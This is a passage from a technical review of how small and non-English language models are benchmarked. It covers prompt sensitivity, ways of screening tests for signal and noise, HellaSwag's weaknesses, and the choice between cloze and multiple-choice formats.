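- **Saturation (Sat):** 1 − (MaxP − AvgP), which is high if the model does almost as well with an average wording as with its best one.
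- **Combined performance score (CPS):** Sat × MaxP, for a product such as a chatbot that has to handle many tasks and wordings.

On LMentry's rhyming task, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Instruct tied for first place with a maximum of 0.74, but its average was only 0.17. These give it a saturation of 0.43 and a combined score of 0.32.

These models had to understand an instruction and write an answer, usually without any solved examples to guide them. Some of the very low scores probably come from a misread instruction or an answer in an unexpected format. A base model that ranks four given answers after five solved examples has fewer ways to fail, so the instability that Mizrahi and colleagues measured is likely larger than in few-shot tests of ARC or HellaSwag. Their argument still applies to those tests. If several prompts are equally reasonable, a score from one of them is a sample from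 a distribution, and a report should indicate how wide that distribution is.

### Estimating the spread cheaply

Running 100 templates in full costs 100 times as much as running one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cut the cost with a method called PromptEval, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. It runs only a small share of the possible pairings of template and question and predicts the rest. In its basic form, the probability that a model answers question j correctly with template i is:

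P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is how well the template suits the model and βⱼ is how hard the question is for it. ARC-Challenge, with its 1,172 questions, shows why the formula is needed. With 100 templates there are 117,200 pairings, and the compute for two ordinary runs covers 2,344 of them. Each template is then tested on only about 23 questions, which gives its accuracy a standard error of almost ten points. But each question is used with two templates, and the fit uses this overlap to tell a good template from one that happened to get easy questions. The fit takes a few seconds on a laptop. PromptEval then combines the observed answers with the predicted ones to estimate an accuracy for every template.

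On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues used PromptEval to estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as many queries as two to four ordinary runs. Estimating the median took the fewest queries, and estimating the extremes took the most. They suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer would achieve and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. PromptEval only needs to know which answers were right, so it would work equally well with answers ranked by log-likelihood.

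Their data on 15 open models support both approaches. The choice of template made little difference to scores averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, scores from the best and worst templates were typically about ten points apart. Subjects average only about 250 questions, so chance changes in individual answers cancel out less. The templates that produced the highest scores also differed between models, so no single template would have been neutral.

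Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, ask how many prompts are enough. They call a sample of n prompts reliable if its average is unlikely to be far from the average over all prompts with the same meaning:

P(|sample average − true average| > ε) < δ

They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the estimated average should be within one percentage point of the true average at least 90% of the time. The definition applies the same requirement to the variance, but this adds almost no constraint for accuracies between 0 and 1. Even a standard deviation of five points across prompts gives a variance of only 0.0025, well below the 0.01 margin.

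To find n, a tester first lists the features of the prompt that may vary, such as the wording of the instruction or the order of the options. The tester then runs one inexpensive reference model on many prompts (Lior and colleagues used 100) and treats its average score as the true score. The tester next draws many subsets of these prompts at each size and finds the smallest size at which 95% of the subsets have an average within one point of that score. Every model in the comparison then runs on that many prompts.

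The number of prompts needed depends mostly on how much scores vary between prompts. If scores vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of one point, about 4 prompts are enough. Two points require about 16 prompts, and four points about 62. Lior and colleagues found that the number differed between tests and between models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 needed at least as many prompts as the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, so the number that was enough for the small model was also enough for the large one. Someone who compares small models should therefore probably use the smallest or least stable of them to estimate how many prompts are needed, although Lior and colleagues did not test models of that size.

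### Rewording the questions

The methods described so far change the text around a question. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reword the question itself and record the share of versions a model answers correctly. They call this share the question's accessibility, and they call the set of shares for a whole test the model's accessibility profile. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the versions, and two other models checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Human annotators agreed with these checks in 97% to 98% of cases.

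Two models can have the same average accuracy but differ in how much their answers depend on a question's wording. Suppose one model answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while a second answers every question correctly in half of its wordings, so both average 50%. Faghih and colleagues use two measures that distinguish them. Access@5 is the chance that a model answers correctly in at least one of five wordings, and Reliable@5 is the chance that it does so in all five. The first model scores 50% on both, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

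Such differences also occur in practice. Across five tests, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, but Llama-3 was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

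Access@5 would be misleading for models that score near chance on a multiple-choice test. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would get at least one of five wordings right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), but its Reliable@5 would be only 0.1%. Maximum performance would also be inflated, though less so. If a model guessed independently on ARC-Challenge with each of 100 templates, its best score would be about 28%, which is more than Manacá-1B scored. Real models repeat many of their guesses across prompts, so the inflation would be smaller, but an average is still a safer measure for small models than a best case.

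Faghih and colleagues found that averaging over wordings ranked models in nearly the same order as the ordinary score, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.90 to 0.99. This favours using a single prompt, except when models' scores are close together, as those of small non-English models often are. Averaging can also be done with the same computation as one ordinary run, by testing half the questions in two wordings each. On five of the six tests, this gave an average about as precise as the usual accuracy.

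### What can go wrong with a fixed prompt

A fixed prompt may suit one family of models better than another. Gu and colleagues reply that a standard should not adapt to the peculiarities of individual models, and that developers should build models that respond sensibly to any reasonable input. This is a fair demand on a finished product, but a weaker defence when the purpose is to find out what a small base model has learned, because a poor score with one layout is weak evidence of what the model knows about science. OLMES also departs from its own principle when it takes the better of two formulations.

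Standardizing on the wrong prompt format can hide real progress. Biderman and colleagues point out that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scores 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze formulation but only 26.5% when it has to choose a letter. They write that if the letter format had been standard at the time, researchers might well have decided that the model's training data was worthless and spent months trying to fix it.

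Publishing a prompt makes a score reproducible, but also makes it easier to inflate by tuning a model to that prompt. According to Biderman and colleagues, some developers trained their models to match the exact format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to the characters between parts of the prompt. A large pool of prompts is harder to tune to, but a developer who knows the pool can still train on it.

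Gu and colleagues tested how much their choice of prompt affected the scores. They changed the punctuation and labels in the template, then three of the five solved examples, then both, and ran five models on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA. The average of the four set-ups was usually within one point of the original score. The largest difference was 1.4 points, for Pythia-1B, the smallest model. They conclude that averaging is not worth four times the computation.

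That conclusion is reasonable for models whose scores are far apart, but their figures also show two close models changing order. On the same ARC-Easy questions, Gemma2-2B is 0.3 points ahead of Llama2-7B with the original prompt and 1.6 points behind with the last variant. Neither gap is larger than sampling error, so the result is effectively a tie, and testing with a single prompt would not have shown how easily the order changes.

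In the same check by Gu and colleagues, changing the prompt format usually moved the score by less than the standard error from the questions, which was 0.8 to 1.5 points on the tests with 1,000 questions. This weakens their case for using only 1,000 questions, which is that more would add little because other sources of variation, such as prompt format, are larger. Cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 questions to 1,000 roughly triples the standard error and loses much of the precision that makes the test useful for small models, so developers of these models should run all of it.

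### Which prompts belong in the average

Averaging over prompts also needs a standard, because two papers' averages are comparable only if both used the same prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open which prompts to use. Lior and colleagues treat all prompts with the same meaning as equally likely, which is convenient but arbitrary. Adding ten near-copies of one template to the pool would count that template ten extra times in the average.

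Few-shot tests of base models also have less to vary than these studies suggest. A Portuguese version of ARC's cloze template could use the labels "Pergunta:" and "Resposta:", or "P:" and "R:", or "Questão:", but there are few other natural choices. The OLMES cloze version of HellaSwag has no labels, so averaging over prompts there mostly means averaging over sets of solved examples, which the harness can draw automatically.

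Computing time is only a minor objection to using many prompts with small models. A 5-shot run of ARC-Challenge has about 4,700 question-option pairs of some 250 tokens each, or a little over a million tokens in total. A model with 1.7 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to process them, which a single GPU can do in a few minutes. Twenty prompts would take about an hour. HellaSwag takes longer because it has almost ten times as many items, but PromptEval could reduce the time. The harness has built-in support for running several prompts on the same test.

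Good templates are harder to get in the target language than in English. Even in English, where automatic rewriting should work best, Mizrahi and colleagues had to discard 10% to 16% of the rewrites. They found that leaving the bad ones in barely changed the rankings, but this may not hold for Nepali. The rewriting model is likely to make more mistakes there, and the same mistake may appear in many templates. A native speaker can write a dozen good templates for ARC in an afternoon. Rewording 1,172 questions, as an accessibility profile requires, takes far more work, and any translation error in the original question would carry over into every version.

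### What would settle the choice

The debate has concentrated on how much a model's score changes with the prompt. For comparing two models, what matters is how much the gap between them changes. If a template costs both models three points, the comparison is unaffected. Roughly, the standard error of a gap is:

√(σ_q² + σ_p² / n)

Here σ_q is the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, σ_p is the standard deviation of the gap from one prompt to another, and n is the number of prompts. Using more prompts reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of prompt. For two models that score about 30% on ARC-Challenge, σ_q is about 1.9 points, or less if they tend to get the same questions right. The table shows how much averaging would help for two possible values of σ_p.

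| Variation of the gap between prompts (σ_p) | Standard error with 1 prompt | Standard error with 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 points | 4.4 | 2.1 |

In the first case, a single prompt is good enough, and the effort of testing more prompts would be better spent on more questions. In the second, a single prompt is too unreliable to tell most small models apart.

The studies discussed here used English prompts, so they do not show which case applies to small models in other languages. The eight Portuguese models that Menezes and colleagues compared would be good ones to test. Native speakers could write about 20 templates for ARC-Challenge, pair each with a different set of five solved examples, and run all eight models with each pair. If σ_p were about one point, Portuguese developers could agree on one prompt and reuse each other's scores with some confidence. If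 it were closer to four, they would need a shared pool of prompts, and the single-prompt scores already published would be a poor guide to which model is better.

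## Choosing tests by how well they register progress in small models

Neither a fixed prompt nor an average over many prompts helps if every model in a comparison scores about 25%. Some developers therefore consider the choice of test more important than the wording of the prompt. They check which tests show progress while a small model is training, and compare models only on those.

### How to screen a test

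Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) needed tests that register progress in small models to build *FineWeb2*, a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. To check whether a filter improved the text, they trained one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, then compared their scores. The models had 1.46 billion parameters, and some runs used only about 30 billion tokens. Working in nine languages, including French, Hindi and Swahili, they found that many of the available tests were so hard that models at this stage scored near chance.

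To find better ones, they trained models on existing datasets in each language, scored them repeatedly during training, and looked for four properties:

- **Monotonicity:** The score should rise as training goes on. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation between training steps and scores, averaged over the models. It is 1 if every score is higher than the one before and near 0 if there is no trend. The minimum is 0.5.
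- **Low noise:** Luck should have little effect. The team trained four models on unfiltered text with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. At each step, they divided the mean of the four scores by their standard deviation. This signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over all steps, must be at least 20.
- **Non-random performance:** The best final score minus the chance level, divided by the standard deviation between the four models near the end of training, must be at least 3.
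- **Ordering consistency:** Models should keep their rank from one step to the next. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The team could not find a reliable threshold, so they reported this value but did not select by it.

The final list, FineTasks, contains 84 of the 197 tests. The team exempted tests that require written answers from the noise limit because it wanted at least one in each language. For multiple-choice tests, it used the cloze formulation and mostly the per-token rule, which is safe here because all the models share a tokenizer. The list includes translations of HellaSwag in every language except Swahili, and ARC or its Easy Set in six of the nine languages. It does not include TruthfulQA in any language.

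The lack of a threshold for ordering consistency is a weakness, because this property matters most for deciding which of two models is better. In Turkish, the reading test Belebele has a noise ratio of 48 and meets the other two requirements, but its ordering consistency is 0.09, so the ranking of the models at one step barely helps predict the ranking at the next. Turkish HellaSwag has an ordering consistency of 0.90.

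### The Portuguese results

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, used a simpler version of the method to choose tests for the successors of the Tucano models. They did not train any models for the screening. Instead, they scored saved checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters that Hugging Face had trained on 11.5 trillion tokens. The checkpoints were about 94 billion tokens apart. For a series of scores m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, they calculated:

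- **Mean absolute change:** the average of |mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ|
- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** the mean of the scores / their standard deviation
- **Rank correlation:** Spearman's correlation between scores and training steps

They also recorded how many tokens the model needed to get five points above chance.

They began with an older set of nine Portuguese tests in which the model has to write its answer. Three of these, ENEM, BLUEX and OAB, use questions from Brazilian university entrance and bar exams. SmolLM3-3B needed between 755 billion and 1.04 trillion tokens of training to score five points above chance on them. It reached that level sooner on most of the other tests, but its scores on those were erratic. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the score changed by an average of 12.7 points between checkpoints. On a test of sentiment in tweets, the score had a slightly negative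 correlation with the amount of training.

Corrêa and colleagues then tried nine tests that use log-likelihoods, with five shots each.

| Test | Tokens to get 5 points above chance (billions) | Mean absolute change (points) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 94 or less | 0.4 | 26.2 | 0.94 |
| ARC-Challenge | 188 | 1.2 | 11.8 | 0.93 |
| CALAME (last word of a passage) | 94 or less | 0.9 | 41.8 | 0.62 |
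| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 94 or less | 2.4 | 19.6 | 0.58 |
| Global PIQA (everyday physics) | 94 or less | 2.6 | 23.1 | 0.58 |
| ASSIN2 paraphrase | 94 or less | 2.5 | 29.0 | 0.27 |
| ASSIN2 entailment | 94 or less | 3.5 | 18.0 | 0.18 |
| MMLU | 755 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 0.92 |
| Belebele | 660 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.95 |

The first five tests became the Easy Set, for models trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. MMLU, Belebele and the three exam tests became the Hard Set, for models trained on more than 660 billion. The team left out the two ASSIN2 tests. Their own Tucano2-0.6B, trained on about 408 billion tokens, later scored close to chance on the Hard Set, as they had predicted from the screening.

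### What the ratio leaves out

The standard deviation in this ratio covers the whole training run, so progress raises the standard deviation and lowers the ratio. On MMLU, a ratio of 6.9 and a mean score of at least 25% imply a standard deviation of at least 3.6 points. If the score had only fluctuated at random, an average change of 1.5 points between checkpoints would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Most of the variation on MMLU is therefore progress. The ASSIN2 paraphrase test has the second-highest ratio in the table, even though its score shows hardly any trend.

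A test on which a model learns nothing can have an even higher ratio. If the scores average 25% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio is 50, which is higher than any in the table. The ratio therefore means little without the rank correlation, which would be near zero for such a test. The correlation, however, ignores the size of the gains, so a score that rises steadily from 25.0% to 25.9% has a correlation of 1. The five-point mark guards against counting such a small gain as progress.

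Penedo and colleagues' ratio compares models at the same training step, so progress does not count as noise. A test on which models score at chance still gets a high ratio, but it fails their requirement of non-random performance. For example, if the best model finished at 25.8%, the result would be 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, below the minimum of 3.

### Telling models apart

Both ratios start from an average score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, start from the differences between models:

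signal = largest gap between any two models / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / mean of those scores

The ratio is signal divided by noise, and the models compared must have been trained with similar amounts of computation. Measuring noise over only the last few checkpoints leaves out most of a model's progress during training. It also takes less computation than training models with different seeds, and the team found that the two kinds of noise are closely related. With 25 models that are all guessing and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, luck alone would produce a gap of about 2 points between the highest and lowest scores, so the test stuck at chance would get a ratio of about 4 instead of 50.

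The team checked whether this ratio identifies useful tests. They used DataDecide, an existing set of models of several sizes, each trained on one of 25 English datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model with 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did, and random guessing would give 50%. Across tests, the ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone explained little.

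The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of the larger ones. It also gives results for bits per byte, an alternative to accuracy.

| English test | Ratio, accuracy | Decision accuracy, accuracy (%) | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3 | 14.9 | 95.3 |
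| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0 | 35.9 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3 | 44.8 | 95.0 |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3 | 8.8 | 72.7 |

HellaSwag accuracy was a worse guide than ARC-Challenge accuracy, even though its ratio was higher. HellaSwag scores hardly fluctuate, but they are also so close together that small models trained on different datasets are hard to tell apart.

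Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts the correct answer and ignores the wrong ones:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

Bits per byte, where lower is better, changes with every small gain in the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy changes only when a different option scores highest. Using bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 tests that Heineman and colleagues examined. A team that already runs the harness has the necessary log-likelihoods and needs no extra computation. However, a model can improve its score by learning the style of the answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a machine-translated test, that could mean learning to expect awkward translations.

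Another easy improvement is to average the scores of a model's last few checkpoints. On English ARC-Challenge, Heineman and colleagues found that scores spanned a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. A one-point gap between two finished models may therefore depend on when each team stopped training.

MMLU predicted the order of the larger models well, which seems to contradict its place in the Portuguese Hard Set. The answer format probably explains much of the discrepancy. Corrêa and colleagues had models answer with a letter, while Penedo and colleagues scored the text of the answers and found that MMLU met their requirements in several languages. The two teams also set different standards for progress. Penedo and colleagues' French MMLU figures imply that their best model finished only about 3 points above chance. That margin was many times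 the noise between seeds but would have missed the five-point mark.

### Four models at 46 billion tokens

Corrêa and colleagues used the Easy Set to compare four kinds of Portuguese training text. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 46 billion tokens of each:

- web text that a classifier had rated as educational
- the remaining web text
- synthetic text, which other language models had written
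- equal parts of educational and synthetic text

The table gives the scores in per cent and repeats the signal-to-noise ratios from the screening.

| Test | Other web text | Educational | Synthetic | Educational and synthetic | Largest gap (points) | Ratio in screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| HellaSwag | 38.3 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 7.7 | 26.2 |
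| Global PIQA | 65 | 82 | 72 | 75 | 17 | 23.1 |
| LAMBADA | 35.2 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 39.0 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| CALAME | 56.5 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

CALAME had the highest ratio in the screening but shows the smallest gap between the models, while ARC-Challenge had the lowest ratio but shows one of the largest gaps. A test's scores can therefore rise smoothly as one model trains and still be little help in choosing between datasets. CALAME's small gap does not make it a bad test, since the four kinds of text may teach a model to predict last words about equally well.

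If the Portuguese ARC-Challenge has about as many questions as the English one, the gap of 8.8 points is more than four standard errors. Each kind of text had only one training run, but luck in training is unlikely to produce a gap that large. The other three models are within two points of each other, which is too close to rank them. Menezes and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge barely separated Portuguese models of this size, so how well it separates them seems to depend heavily on what they have read. The result for synthetic text calls for some caution because Corrêa and colleagues deliberately included many multiple-choice questions in it, knowing that tests use them. But they removed passages that overlapped with the tests, and the model that read only educational web text did about as well.

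The 17-point gap on Global PIQA is less impressive than it looks. Every score Corrêa and colleagues report for this test is a whole percentage, which suggests that it has only 100 questions. A score of 75% would then have a standard error of more than four points. The screening could not reveal this uncertainty because every checkpoint answered the same questions.

### The model behind the screening

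The token counts from the screening apply to SmolLM3-3B, which is larger than most of the models that might be tested on the Easy Set and had only a small share of Portuguese in its training text. It needed 188 billion tokens to pass 30% on ARC-Challenge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on educational Portuguese passed 30% within 46 billion, while the one trained on the remaining web text was still at chance. In the tests by Menezes and colleagues, Tucano-160m was also at chance, after far more Portuguese text. "Fewer than 200 billion tokens" is therefore a rough guide at best. A team that has saved checkpoints of its own model can easily screen the tests with those instead.

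Screened tests also become somewhat less neutral once developers use them to guide training. While training Tucano2-0.6B, Corrêa and colleagues adjusted the mix of training data based on the model's average score on the Easy Set. The score still shows whether the adjustments worked, but it overstates the model's ability relative to models not tuned to these tests. Penedo and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their finished method on languages they had not used to design it.

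### A clean signal of the wrong thing

All of these methods use only a test's own scores. A spelling test could pass every one of them, since spelling improves steadily with training and differs between models. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors are also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so we would expect about seven by chance.

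HellaSwag is the most important case because it does so well in the screenings. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) argue that the test does not measure commonsense. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet review all 10,042 English validation questions. The model marked 40% of the descriptions as ungrammatical, including nearly all of those from video captions. It rated at least one "wrong" ending as good as the correct one in 21% of the questions, and marked at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 85%.

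They also removed the descriptions and had ten models choose among the endings alone. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. Some agreement is harmless, since a sensible ending can be more probable than a silly one in any context. The stronger evidence is that when the team replaced the descriptions with meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, fell only from 63% to 49%. Chance is 25%, so 24 of the model's original 38 points above chance did not depend on the description. Zellers and colleagues had filtered the fake endings to prevent this, but today's small models can identify many of those that remain.

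Chizhov and colleagues at first concluded that developers should stop using HellaSwag in its current form, and they released GoldenSwag, a small subset of better questions. They softened this position in a revised version of their paper, calling HellaSwag a weak measure of commonsense that "may still provide a useful engineering signal" alongside other tests. They also warned that strict filtering would remove most of the video captions, leaving mainly the WikiHow items, which cover a narrow range of situations.

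The Portuguese data comparison supports the milder view. The four kinds of training text rank in the same order on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, although HellaSwag tests story endings and ARC-Challenge tests science facts. Two unrelated tests would rank four models in the same order only once in 24 times. HellaSwag therefore seems to measure something that good training text improves, perhaps a general ability to recognize natural, coherent sentences. That makes it useful for choosing between two datasets, but a higher score is weak evidence that a model has more commonsense.

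## Whether a small model should be shown the answer options

MMLU's usefulness for small models seems to depend on whether they have to answer with a letter. Changing only the format can reduce a good score to chance level. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze formulation but 26.5% in the multiple-choice one. Biderman and colleagues examined the output and concluded that the model fails to follow the multiple-choice format.

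### Which models can answer with a letter

Gu and colleagues ran their 15 base models in both formulations. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, did the same with 22 newer models, about half of them instruction-tuned. The table gives English scores, in per cent, for small base models shown five solved examples. The first four rows come from Gu and colleagues and the last three from Lee and colleagues, who used other templates and normalised by tokens, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

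| Model | Year | ARC-Easy, cloze | ARC-Easy, multiple-choice | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2023 | 63.4 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 24.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 2024 | 68.3 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 25.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2024 | 69.5 | 24.3 | 38.1 | 26.4 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 2024 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2024 | 68.8 | 46.0 | 37.3 | 34.4 |
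| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2025 | 70.7 | 83.4 | 40.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2025 | 79.6 | 92.6 | 54.5 | 81.8 |

Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and TinyLlama score at chance whenever they have to answer with a letter. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, though smaller than all three, does much better when it answers with a letter than when it doesn't. On ARC-Easy, it scores two points higher than Llama-3.2-1B in the cloze formulation and 37 points higher in the multiple-choice formulation.

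Size therefore does not explain which models can answer with letters. OLMo-7B scores 27.0% on ARC-Easy with letters, while OLMo-7B-0424, a later model of the same size, scores 83.6%. Their cloze scores are much closer, at 78.9% and 81.5%. Gu and colleagues tracked the later model's MMLU scores during training. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The cloze formulation understates the ability of the strongest model they tested, Llama3-70B, which scores 69.0% on ARC-Challenge that way and 93.7% with letters.

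Biderman and colleagues found the same split in five open models that they tested without solved examples. On MMLU, they compared scoring the answer letters with scoring the text of the listed options.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice | MMLU, options listed and text scored | MMLU, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
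| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

Falcon-7B is 10 points behind Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge in the cloze formulation and more than 46 points behind in the multiple-choice one. The two formulations rank the five models in nearly the same order but show very different gaps between them.

### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

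In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) coined the term "symbol binding" for the skill of tying an answer to its letter. They measure it by asking the same question with the options in every possible order, which makes 24 versions for four options. The score is the share of versions in which the model picks its own most frequent answer. A model that always replies "A" scores 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. A model can score 100% with wrong answers, since the score measures only consistency. They suggest that training on computer code helps with symbol binding, because programs constantly refer to items by a name or a position in a list.

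*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) has an even simpler check. It uses questions that include their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. These questions require no knowledge, so a model that fails them has trouble with the format. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports evidence from inside language models that they first settle on an option, then connect it to a letter shortly before answering.

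Instruction tuning can make a model better at answering with letters without improving its knowledge of the subject. In the five-shot results of Lee and colleagues, instruction tuning changed Llama-3.2-1B's score on ARC-Challenge from 37.3% to 36.8% in the cloze formulation, but from 34.4% to 53.9% with letters. The tuning probably taught the model little science, so most of the nearly 20-point gain must come from handling the format better. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that fine-tuned models still favoured certain options, mainly because they were weak at linking each letter to the text of its option (symbol binding). They reduced this bias by training the models on the text of the options as well as the letters.

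Listing the options seems to hurt a small model even when it doesn't have to answer with a letter. Falcon-7B scores 25.4% on MMLU with letters and 29.1% when the options are listed but their text is scored. Gu and colleagues measured it at 39.3% with no list, also without normalisation, though they used five solved examples, which accounts for some of the difference. Perhaps a weak model readily copies any phrase already in the prompt, so listing the options makes all four likely and the question matters less.

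Some models also fail to recognise the task. On HellaSwag, Lee and colleagues found that a Mistral base model with 24 billion parameters scored 25.2% with letters and no examples, and 74.6% after one example. Llama-3.2-1B stayed between 25% and 26% even with ten examples, although it scores about 63% in the cloze formulation. Lee and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind inherently suit the cloze formulation. This holds for all their base models with up to 3 billion parameters, but not for Qwen3-4B-Base, which after ten examples scores 82.2% with letters and 72.6% without them.

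### Questions that need their options

Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, argues that the cloze formulation is unfair to the model. His example is a question asking which of several things has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, and wrong if they include a horse. He had GPT-4o sort the ARC questions and found that 21% of the Easy Set and 31% of the Challenge Set were hard to answer without seeing the alternatives.

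Listing the options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on ARC-Challenge from 64% to 93%. The unfair questions probably account for only part of this gain. If the model guessed on those questions, which make up 31% of the test, and answered 93% of the others correctly in the cloze formulation, it would score about 72%. Its actual cloze score was eight points lower, and that difference must have another cause, such as correct answers with unusual wording.

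Borchmann also points out that people see all the options when they take a test, so their scores are comparable only with model scores from the multiple-choice formulation. Single-letter answers need no normalisation, and the format works with commercial models that return text but no probabilities. He would keep the cloze formulation for HellaSwag and other tests in which the answer continues a text.

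Borchmann found that developers had switched between the cloze and multiple-choice formulations without announcing it. He reran published models both ways and checked which score matched the reported one. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of more than 35 points. When Borchmann used the same formulation for both models, he measured a gain of 7 points with cloze and 12 with multiple choice.

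The models in that comparison all have at least 6 billion parameters, and the argument is much weaker for smaller ones. A model that guessed on the unfair 31% of questions could still reach 77% by answering all the others correctly, so the unfair questions do not limit a model that scores 35%. They do add noise, and if two models both guess on them, the gap between the models shrinks by almost a third. Removing them would leave about 810 questions and make the gap roughly 20% larger relative to its standard error. Developers who use the cloze formulation could therefore address much of Borchmann's objection by filtering the test.

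### What developers do in other languages

Several multilingual projects use the cloze formulation for base models. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) uses it in Chinese, French, German, Arabic and Danish because it is more reliable early in training. *Global PIQA* (2025), which covers more than 100 languages, uses it for base models and asks instruction-tuned models to write an answer. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes the multiple-choice formulation as suited to later evaluations, usually with several examples. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent choices would be, because *DCAD-2000* and the data-selection study both draw on FineTasks, the screening by Penedo and colleagues.

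*FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), a Finnish project, tested both formulations. The team trained four base models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, plus an English one as a control. They wrote five prompts per formulation for each test and screened the tests with criteria adapted from FineTasks. A human translation of ARC-Challenge passed in both formulations.

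This result is surprising after the English ones, since 100 billion tokens is only a quarter of what OLMo-7B-0424 needed for MMLU, but a test can meet the criteria with very low scores. The criterion for non-random performance requires a value of at least zero, and the formula replaces every negative value with zero, so no test can fail it. The noise criterion requires scores to exceed chance by only three times their fluctuation over the last five measurements. If scores fluctuated by half a point, 26.6% would be enough. Passing therefore shows that the models had begun to do better than guessing when shown the options, but the cloze formulation could still give a much stronger signal.

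Kytöniemi and colleagues also tested four instruction-tuned models with 17 billion or more active parameters. On a Finnish version of GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, all four scored above 60% in the cloze formulation and near chance in the multiple-choice one. With one example in the prompt, three of them did at least as well with the options as without. The fourth, the Finnish model Poro 34B Chat, stayed near chance. Its score on a test of analogies also fell from 87% to 53% when the prompt listed the options. Option letters cannot be the main reason for that drop, because the prompts appear to mark each option with the Finnish word for "option" instead. As with Falcon-7B, the list itself seems to have hurt performance.

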